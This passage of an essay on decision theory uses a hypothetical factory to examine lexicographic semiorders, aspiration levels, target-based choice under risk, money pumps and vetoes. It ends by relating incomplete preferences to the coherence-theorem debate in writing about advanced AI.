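How serious this is for a firm depends on who sets the agenda. The firm will look consistent from outside if proposals always go through the same office in the same order, but not if the sales manager can move his own proposal to the top when it faces an awkward rival proposal.

### Differences too small to notice

Real managers would hardly give up $100 million in sales for one dollar of profit. They would treat two plans that close in profit as equally profitable and compare their sales. This seems more sensible than Encarnación's strict order, but it can make the firm's choices inconsistent, which the strict order does not.

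Suppose the factory has to hire a trucking company. The managers care first about delivery time, but they ignore differences of two days or less. If two companies' delivery times are that close, the managers choose the cheaper company.

| Company | Delivery time | Cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 days | $300,000 |
| Y | 8 days | $250,000 |
| Z | 10 days | $200,000 |

X and Y differ by only two days, so they choose Y because it is cheaper. They choose Z over Y for the same reason. But X and Z differ by four days, which they do care about, so they choose X over Z. A utility function would have to score Y higher than X, Z higher than Y, and X higher than Z, which is impossible.

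This is an example of a lexicographic semiorder, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1969. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, define it as a rule that decides between two options by the first criterion on which they differ by more than a fixed threshold. They extend Tversky's idea from pairs of options to a general theory of choice, and relate it to their 2007 work on decision makers who apply several criteria in a fixed order.

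With all three companies available, the managers can apply the criteria by elimination. They eliminate Z because X is faster by more than two days, then choose between X and Y on cost and hire Y. But if X, which they weren't going to hire, then withdraws its offer, Z is no longer eliminated, and they hire Z instead of Y.

The departments of a firm could easily produce the same result. Suppose the sales department sees all the offers first and rejects one only when another company is clearly faster. The finance department then chooses the cheapest of the remaining offers. Each department's criterion is reasonable and consistent, but the sales department's is incomplete, because it ranks X above Z and does not rank the other two pairs.

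The checklist theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires every criterion to be complete and transitive. A pass-or-fail test always meets this requirement. If X and Y get the same result, and so do Y and Z, then X and Z must too. "About equally fast" isn't transitive, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

A fixed level would remove the cycle. If the managers require delivery within 8 days and then choose the cheapest company that provides it, they rank Y first, X second and Z last. However, they then treat delivery in 8 days very differently from delivery in 8.1 days, and delivery in one day the same as delivery in 8 days. Cyert and March proposed aspiration levels to describe how firms behave, not to keep choices consistent, but levels do have this advantage over a manager's sense of what is close enough.

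### When results are uncertain

All of these firms know the outcome of each plan in advance. A real firm's plan to deliver within 10 days may miss its target because a truck breaks down, so the firm is choosing between gambles.

The size of the scores matters when the factory chooses under risk. Suppose it can have plan B for certain, or take a gamble that leads to plan C with probability p and to plan A otherwise. Under expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 for A, B and C, the gamble has an expected score of 3p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so the factory takes it if p is above 50 percent. With weights of 100 for delivery and 1 for steady output, the scores are 1, 100 and 101, and the factory takes the gamble only if p is above 99 percent.

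Under certainty these two factories always made the same choices. To decide about the gamble, a factory has to decide how much more valuable delivery is than steady output, which is the question Cyert and March's firm has avoided. A factory could still avoid it by maximizing the chance of meeting the delivery target and using the chance of steady output only to break ties. It would then turn down even a 99.9999 percent chance of plan C, because plan B is certain to deliver on time.

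#### Maximizing the chance of meeting every target

A firm can also choose the plan most likely to meet all its targets together. This maximizes expected utility if the utility function gives 1 to any outcome that meets every target and 0 to any other, because a plan's expected utility is then the probability that it meets them all.

Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility*, make this point for a single target, and observe that executives who set fixed targets are in effect asking managers to act on such a utility function. This can have alarming results. Suppose a manager with a profit target of $8 million can either earn $7.9 million for certain or take a project with a 10 percent chance of earning $8 million and a 90 percent chance of bankrupting the firm. He takes the project because it is the only option that could meet the target.

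The connection also works in the opposite direction. Abbas and Matheson cite research by Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996) and by Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in which maximizing expected utility is equivalent to maximizing the chance of meeting an uncertain target. Suppose a manager doesn't know what profit the owners will insist on, and thinks any figure from zero to $10 million is equally likely, regardless of his own results. A profit of $6 million then has a 60 percent chance of being enough, and one of $7 million has a 70 percent chance, whereas both would fall short of a fixed target of $8 million. If his profit is bound to fall between zero and $10 million, he should maximize expected profit to have the best chance of meeting the uncertain target.

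Abbas and Matheson also ask what fixed target an executive should set for a manager so that he makes the decision she would have made. For each gamble, they choose the target so that the probability of reaching it equals the gamble's expected utility (on a scale from 0 to 1). In one of their examples, the outcome lies between $0 and $200, with $100 the most likely, and the executive dislikes risk. The expected utility is about 0.9, so the target is about $45, which the gamble has about a 90 percent chance of reaching. If she were neutral towards risk, the target would be $100. A manager who compares gambles by their chances of reaching these targets ranks them as she would, but each gamble needs its own target, so she can't set one target for all of them.

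#### Requiring each target separately

With several targets, a plan's chance of meeting all of them can be very different from its chance of meeting each one.

| Plan | Chance of meeting the delivery target | Chance of meeting the variation target | Chance of meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| K | 60% | 60% | 20% |

Plan J meets both targets in good quarters and neither in bad ones. Plan K nearly always meets one target or the other, but not both. A firm that maximizes the chance of meeting both targets chooses J, although each department would be more likely to meet its own target under K. A coalition might therefore prefer to promise each department at least a certain chance of meeting its target, such as 55 percent, which K would provide and J would not.

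This rule conflicts with the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility, even though it looks like a small change. Under the axiom, a firm that prefers gamble L to gamble M should also prefer a coin toss between L and some third gamble N to a coin toss between M and N. If the coin comes up N, the choice between L and M makes no difference, and otherwise the firm gets the one it prefers. Likewise, a firm that is indifferent between L and M should be indifferent between the two coin tosses.

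Suppose the factory requires each target to have at least a 50 percent chance of being met, and can't afford plan C. Plan A never meets the delivery target and plan B never meets the variation target, so the factory rejects both as equally unacceptable. The independence axiom implies that tossing a coin between A and B should be no better than choosing B. But the coin toss has a 50 percent chance of meeting each target, so the factory accepts it, even though it can never meet both at once.

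The axiom also fails with a single target. Suppose a firm considers only plans that give it at least a 90 percent chance of having enough cash, and chooses the one with the highest expected profit.

| Choice | Chance of enough cash | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| L | 90% | $5.0m |
| M | 80% | $9.0m |
| Coin toss between L and N | 95% | $4.5m |
| Coin toss between M and N | 90% | $6.5m |

Plan N is certain to leave enough cash and has an expected profit of $4 million. The firm has to choose L over M because M is too risky. But both coin tosses are safe enough, so it chooses the one with M. Its preference reverses because the chance of getting N makes up for M's risk.

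Such a firm can still have a utility function if one treats each gamble as a single option. In the cash example, one can give every gamble that meets the 90 percent requirement a score equal to its expected profit, and every other gamble a lower score than any of these. But the firm has no scores for individual outcomes that it could average to evaluate a gamble. Its view of a risky plan depends on the total risk, including the parts its choice can't affect.

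Changing plans every quarter is a familiar counterpart to the factory's coin toss, and it gives each department what it wants half of the time. If the firm has promised only to meet each target in at least two quarters out of four, it can keep both promises by alternating, though it pays $80,000 for each change.

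## What changes when attention and targets shift

A factory that tests every plan against fixed aspiration levels in a fixed order has a utility function and never pays to switch back and forth between plans. In Cyert and March's firm, neither the order nor the levels are fixed. Its attention state, the goal it is acting on when it chooses, changes from quarter to quarter, and its aspiration levels rise and fall with its results.

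### Why no score for the plans explains the reversals

The two-plan factory pays $80,000 at the end of quarter 1 to change from plan A (steady production) to plan B (production to order), and another $80,000 at the end of quarter 2 to change back. Suppose it scores each option with u(plan, x), where x is its total spending on changes so far, and always chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose also that under any given plan it would rather have spent less.

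1. At the end of quarter 1, the factory could keep plan A and spend nothing. It chooses B instead, so u(B, 80,000) ≥ u(A, 0).
2. At the end of quarter 2, it could keep plan B and spend nothing more. It chooses A instead, so u(A, 160,000) ≥ u(B, 80,000).
3. Together, these give u(A, 160,000) ≥ u(A, 0). The factory would have to like plan A at least as much after spending $160,000 as before spending anything, which contradicts the assumption about money.

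This proof depends on the payments. If changes were free, the factory could score both plans equally and switch between them at will. The proof also requires the score to stay the same from one quarter to the next. A factory whose customers were always in a hurry in spring could sensibly prefer B in spring and A in summer, but here the customers, costs and plans never change.

### Who collects the money

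Philosophers call this kind of loop a money pump. An agent accepts each trade in a series and ends up where it began, with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from 1955. A professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps the professor has his original offer again and the dean has $60.

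The factory repeats its cycle twice a year, at a cost of $320,000. Some of the money goes to suppliers for new contracts, and the rest goes to retraining and rescheduling. The factory has no counterpart to the dean, since nobody planned the sequence or profits from the whole of it. But a supplier could exploit the pattern once it became obvious, by raising the price of a new contract. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, describes the exploiter in such arguments as someone who knows no more than the agent does. The supplier would fit this description, since the factory has copies of the same contracts.

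The factory also gets two quarters of quick deliveries for its money, while the professor gets nothing from holding a contract for a minute.

A deeper difference is that the professor's preferences stay the same throughout, as Gustafsson requires in all his cases. Gustafsson discusses a defence by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares a person at different times to the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does what is best for himself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson replies that, unlike the two players, the person's earlier and later selves have the same preferences, so they should be able to avoid the loss. This reply doesn't apply to the factory, which acts on the sales department's preference in one quarter and the production department's in the next.

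Suppose each department values a quarter on its preferred plan at $60,000, and they split the cost of each change equally. A department that looks only one quarter ahead gains $20,000 by demanding a change. Over the year, however, it gets two quarters on its preferred plan, worth $120,000, and pays $160,000 towards four changes, so it loses $40,000. Even the sales department would have done better if the factory had stayed on plan A all year, since it would have gained nothing and paid nothing.

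### What the firm would have to notice

The professor loses money because he treats each swap as the last. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says this form of the money-pump argument has a serious flaw, and the post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a similar objection. If the professor knew all three offers in advance, he could reason backwards. He would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave him a full professor and $60 poorer. He would rather be an assistant professor and $20 poorer, so he would stop after the first swap.

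The factory could stop its loop if its managers remembered the last change of plan or anticipated the next one. At the end of quarter 2, somebody would have to recall that the factory left plan A three months earlier because customers waited 20 days, and realize that going back would bring the same wait. Or a sales manager who expected production to reverse his change after one quarter would compare the $60,000 benefit with two bills of $40,000 and keep plan A. The firm's files contain the figures for both comparisons.

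Foresight can also make matters worse. The sales manager might sign a supplier contract with a large cancellation fee, so that production couldn't afford to change the plan back. The departments would then spend money to block each other's changes as well as to change plans.

Foresight also fails to protect an agent whose preferences are cyclic at a single moment. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a sequence of offers that exploits such an agent. It works on the managers who preferred trucking company Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z.

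Suppose the managers currently employ company X. A broker offers to let them keep X for a fee of $1,000. If they refuse, he offers Z, and if they refuse again, he offers Y. If they refuse all three offers, they keep X for free. The managers know that they would choose Y over X at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between Z and Y, and they would choose Z. That makes the first offer a choice between Z and keeping X for a fee. X is four days faster than Z, so they pay the $1,000, even though they could have kept X for free by refusing all three offers.

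The two-plan factory is safe from this trick because it has a single ranking of its plans at any given meeting. Its problem is that the ranking changes from one meeting to the next.

### Whether the firm is paying for turns

A good defense of the factory is that it wants sequences in which each goal gets a turn, and it gets them by changing plans. Suppose a manager tolerates one bad quarter, but a second in a row costs the firm $200,000 on average because he may resign. Then, after each quarter, keeping the same plan costs $200,000 and changing it costs $80,000, so the factory should alternate plans, and the $320,000 is worth spending.

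This explanation would be wrong if the managers were willing to wait two quarters. The factory could then run plan A in the first and fourth quarters and plan B in the second and third. Each department would still get two quarters, but the factory would need only two changes, at a cost of $160,000. If the firm knew this and still changed plans every quarter, the need to give each department a turn would not explain why it paid for the extra changes.

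A contractor could also offer the factory four changes for $250,000, paid in advance, instead of $80,000 each. A firm that wants to alternate between goals should accept and save $70,000. A firm that believes each change will be the last would refuse, because it expects to need only one.

The clearest refutation would be a firm that switched plans and then switched back with no production in between. Suppose the managers read the delivery report on Monday and commit $80,000 to plan B. On Friday, before any orders have gone out under plan B, they read a forecast of uneven output and commit another $80,000 to going back. The firm would have committed $160,000 to return to its original plan without either department having had a turn, which is a money pump in the full sense. Cyert and March's account makes this unlikely, because attention usually shifts when results arrive, which takes time.

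### Why some utility function always fits

If a utility function may depend on anything at all, there is always one that the factory maximizes. One such function scores each possible history of the factory, meaning a complete record of its circumstances and choices. A history scores 1 if every choice in it is the one the factory would in fact make in those circumstances, and 0 otherwise. The factory always takes the option that keeps its score at 1, so it maximizes this function. The same construction would fit a factory that chose its plans by any other rule, however arbitrary.

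Scores for pairs of plan and attention state are only slightly more demanding. A plan can score $100,000 if it meets the goal the factory is attending to and nothing if it doesn't, minus the cost of any change. When the factory is attending to delivery, changing to B scores $20,000 and staying on A scores zero. When it is attending to variation in output, changing to A scores $20,000 and staying on B scores zero. With two plans, such scores always exist. With more plans, the factory might have cyclic preferences within one attention state, as with the trucking companies, but including the list of available plans in the state restores the function.

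These scores don't measure whether the year was worth $320,000. Multiplying all the $100,000 scores for delivery by ten would not change any choice, because the factory never chooses which goal to attend to.

Gustafsson sees the same danger in arguments about cyclic preferences. If one may always describe "plan A after a change" as a different outcome from "plan A", no sequence of choices can be inconsistent. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Applying this rule to the factory still takes judgment, because a sales manager who has just waited three months may reasonably care how the factory got to plan A.

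The alternative is to restrict in advance what the score can depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, for example, Wentworth (2024) considers agents that care only about the state of the world at some final time. On that assumption the factory clearly fails, since it ends the year on plan A with $320,000 less than if it had done nothing. But the restriction is too severe for a factory, which makes goods all year.

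A milder restriction is to add up a fixed score for each quarter, say a for plan A and b for plan B, in thousands of dollars. Alternating over the year includes three changes before the last quarter begins, at 80 each, so it is worth 2a + 2b − 240. This is at least as good as staying on A (worth 4a) only if b − a ≥ 120, and at least as good as changing to B once (worth a + 3b − 80) only if a − b ≥ 160. These conditions can't both hold, so alternating is always worse than at least one of the other two options.

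| What the score may depend on | Can it explain the alternation? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and the money spent | No | A paid round trip |
| The sum of fixed scores for each quarter's plan, minus spending | No | Repeated paid changes |
| This quarter's plan and the last quarter's, with a fixed cost for waiting | Yes | Changing plans when a change costs more than waiting |
| The plan and the goal under attention | Yes | Paying to leave plan B for plan A while delivery has attention |
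| The whole history | Yes | Nothing |

The claim in the fourth row can be tested only if a researcher can observe attention separately from the choice, for instance in the minutes of a meeting. Otherwise the researcher can infer attention to delivery from every move to plan B, and the claim becomes as untestable as the one in the last row.

### Levels that follow past results

Moving aspiration levels can produce reversals even when attention never shifts. Suppose the factory renews its trucking contract every quarter and hires the cheapest company whose normal delivery time meets its current aspiration level. Its level for the next quarter is the average of its current level and its latest delivery time, a simple case of Cyert and March's updating rule. It can choose between Y, which normally takes 8 days and costs $250,000, and Z, which normally takes 10 days and costs $200,000. Changing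 companies costs $5,000.

| Quarter | Level | Company hired | Actual delivery time | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | Z | 6 days (light traffic) | 8 days |
| 2 | 8 days | Y | 12 days (snow) | 10 days |
| 3 | 10 days | Z | 10 days | 10 days |

The factory pays to replace Z with Y and then pays to replace Y with Z, although neither company's offer has changed. By the same proof as before, no score assigned to companies and money can fit these choices. The factory drops Z because a lucky, unusually quick quarter from Z raised the factory's standard. A maximizer might also change companies after new results, but such a quarter would only improve its opinion of Z.

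A score for each pair of company and level does fit the factory's choices, since the factory ranks companies consistently at any fixed level. But if a researcher may choose the level afterwards, the score can explain any choice, because a level of 9 days accounts for hiring Y and a level of 10 accounts for hiring Z. The claim becomes testable if the researcher fixes the weights in the updating rule beforehand and calculates each level from recorded results. Hiring Y when the calculated level was 10 days would then refute it.

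### Vetoes and rotating control

Suppose the factory changed its plan only when both managers agreed. On plan A, the sales manager would propose B and the production manager would refuse. On plan B, the production manager would propose A and the sales manager would refuse. The factory would stay on whichever plan it had and spend nothing on changes. Nobody could lead it through a longer series of changes back to its starting plan either, because each accepted change would leave at least one manager better off and neither worse off by his own ranking.

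This factory has incomplete preferences, because it neither ranks A and B nor judges them equally good. If it were indifferent, a $10,000 bonus would be enough to move it from A to B. But the production manager refuses the bonus, and when the factory is on plan B, the sales manager refuses the same bonus for moving to A. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) analyse tests of this kind in *Small amendment arguments* and conclude that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

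Wentworth built a general theory on such committees in his 2019 essay "Why Subagents?". Wentworth and Lorell (2023) recount in *Why Not Subagents?* that he argued that a financial market has no utility function of its own, though each of its traders has one, and that nobody can exploit it. He then argued that one can view any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a market or committee of utility-maximizing agents.

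In the two-plan factory, by contrast, control passes to whichever department's goal has been missed, so the factory can cycle between plans even though each department is consistent. Cyert and March's firm mostly resembles this second kind of divided agent, because nobody checks a remedy against the other goals. But its members also have a blunt veto, since they can leave or not cooperate. Gibbons cites the management writer Chester Barnard, who argued in 1938 that good executives don't issue orders people cannot or will not obey. The sales manager may therefore be able to keep a return to plan A from lasting, even though he can't prevent it.

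When a firm has slack, managers whose goals would otherwise take turns controlling decisions can come close to agreeing. While the factory can afford plan C and its warehouse stock, neither manager wants a change, so the firm has no reason to shift its attention from one goal to another.

A rule against reversals costs nothing. Suppose neither department may undo a change within a year without the other's consent. The factory changes to plan B at the end of quarter 1, and the sales manager can block a return for twelve months. Spending on changes falls from $320,000 a year to $80,000, and a permanent rule would end this spending after the first change. The rule gives the department that most recently got its way a veto over reversal, so each department has a strong reason to make its change before the other does.

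The drawback of vetoes is that they can bring a firm to a standstill, as they did in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations. A factory with vetoes might stay on plan A for ten years because it happened to start there.

### Whether avoiding waste requires complete preferences

The factory with vetoes has no utility function, yet it never pays to end up back where it started. This is relevant to a claim people often make when writing about advanced AI, that "coherence theorems" show that any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this.

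John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem states that one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

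Completeness therefore needs a separate argument, and the obvious one is another money pump. An agent holds A and has no preference between A and B, or between B and A⁻, which is A with a little less money. It might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, leaving it with something strictly worse than it had.

The agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option the agent likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that gave up A for B would refuse A⁻ and so avoid the loss.

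He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. That could happen only if the agent, after giving up A, strictly preferred the forbidden A⁻ to B. But then it would prefer A to A⁻ and A⁻ to B, and therefore A to B. Both possible results of giving up A would be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have kept A.

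In the two-plan factory, the policy is harder to comply with. At the end of quarter 2, it forbids a return to plan A with $160,000 spent, because the factory earlier turned down plan A with nothing spent, which every department agrees is better. But the factory is now attending to variation in output, and the production manager strictly prefers A to B even at that price. The policy therefore overrides the preference that currently governs the factory's choice, much as a rule against reversals does.

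#### Objections and later work

Gustafsson had already argued that rejected options should not influence later choices. He holds that once A is gone, only the options still available should matter, and the rest is a sunk cost. The production manager could say the same about the $80,000 the factory spent in March. But Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas Thornley is asking how capable agents will behave. A firm does not have to settle what rationality requires before adopting a rule that saves it $240,000 a year.

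Wentworth and Lorell object that agents with vetoes miss possible gains, and Wentworth withdrew his 2019 view for this reason. In their example, two friends share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so David averages 2 and John averages 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy and pepperoni half the time each, and David averages 2.5 and John 2. If one swap is offered more often than the other, they can use a lottery to decide which swaps go through, so that neither gets too much of the gain.

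An agreement like this completes the pair's preferences, since they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences have an incentive to become utility maximizers. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this rigorously, and that it can fail if the parties disagree about which offers are likely.

Another obstacle is that members of Cyert and March's firm often can't write binding contracts about future decisions, so the sales manager can benefit from the first concession and then veto the second. The argument still shows what a firm loses by never settling a rate between its goals. Grace (2021) defends the milder claim in her title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. "Force" seems the right word for the factory's situation, because $320,000 a year gives somebody a reason to settle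 the rate but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

Petersen (2023) replied to Wentworth and Lorell with formal results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent considers the plans acceptable to it now and avoids any that are strictly dominated by a plan that was available earlier. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, so preferences don't have to be transitive.

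Petersen also considers whether such an agent would come to behave as if its preferences were complete, as its past choices ruled out more and more options. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it was bound to choose hay. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that the rule only moves all of this narrowing to the first step.

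For the firm, the more important limit is that Petersen assumes stable preferences. His results apply to the factory with vetoes, where each manager wants the same thing all year, but not to a factory where a different manager decides each quarter.

### When the factory is consistent and when someone can exploit it

| How the factory decides | Is there a utility function? | Does it pay for round trips? |
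|---|---|---|
| It tests every plan by fixed levels in a fixed order | Yes, over plans | No |
| Both managers must approve every change | No, because it doesn't rank A against B | No |
| It takes turns deliberately, at a known cost of waiting | Yes, over successive pairs of plans | Yes, when a turn is worth the price |
| The department with the missed goal decides | Only if the score may depend on attention or history | Yes |
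| The same, with a one-year rule against reversals | Only if the score may depend on attention or history | At most one every two years |

In the fourth row, the factory wastes money whether or not anyone is trying to take it. An outsider can profit only if he can sell the changes himself and the firm fails to notice what they cost. The firm's profit goal limits how much he can take. Suppose the factory has a surplus of $100,000 a quarter and must keep $20,000 to meet its profit goal. A supplier can charge up to $80,000 for each change. If he charges more, the firm misses its goal and someone starts checking the bills.

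A larger surplus raises this limit until the surplus reaches $320,000. The factory can then pay $300,000 for its stock of finished goods, meet all its goals and stop changing plans. The supplier's best customer is therefore a factory with a surplus slightly below $320,000, which could pay him almost $300,000 a quarter before anyone had a reason to object.
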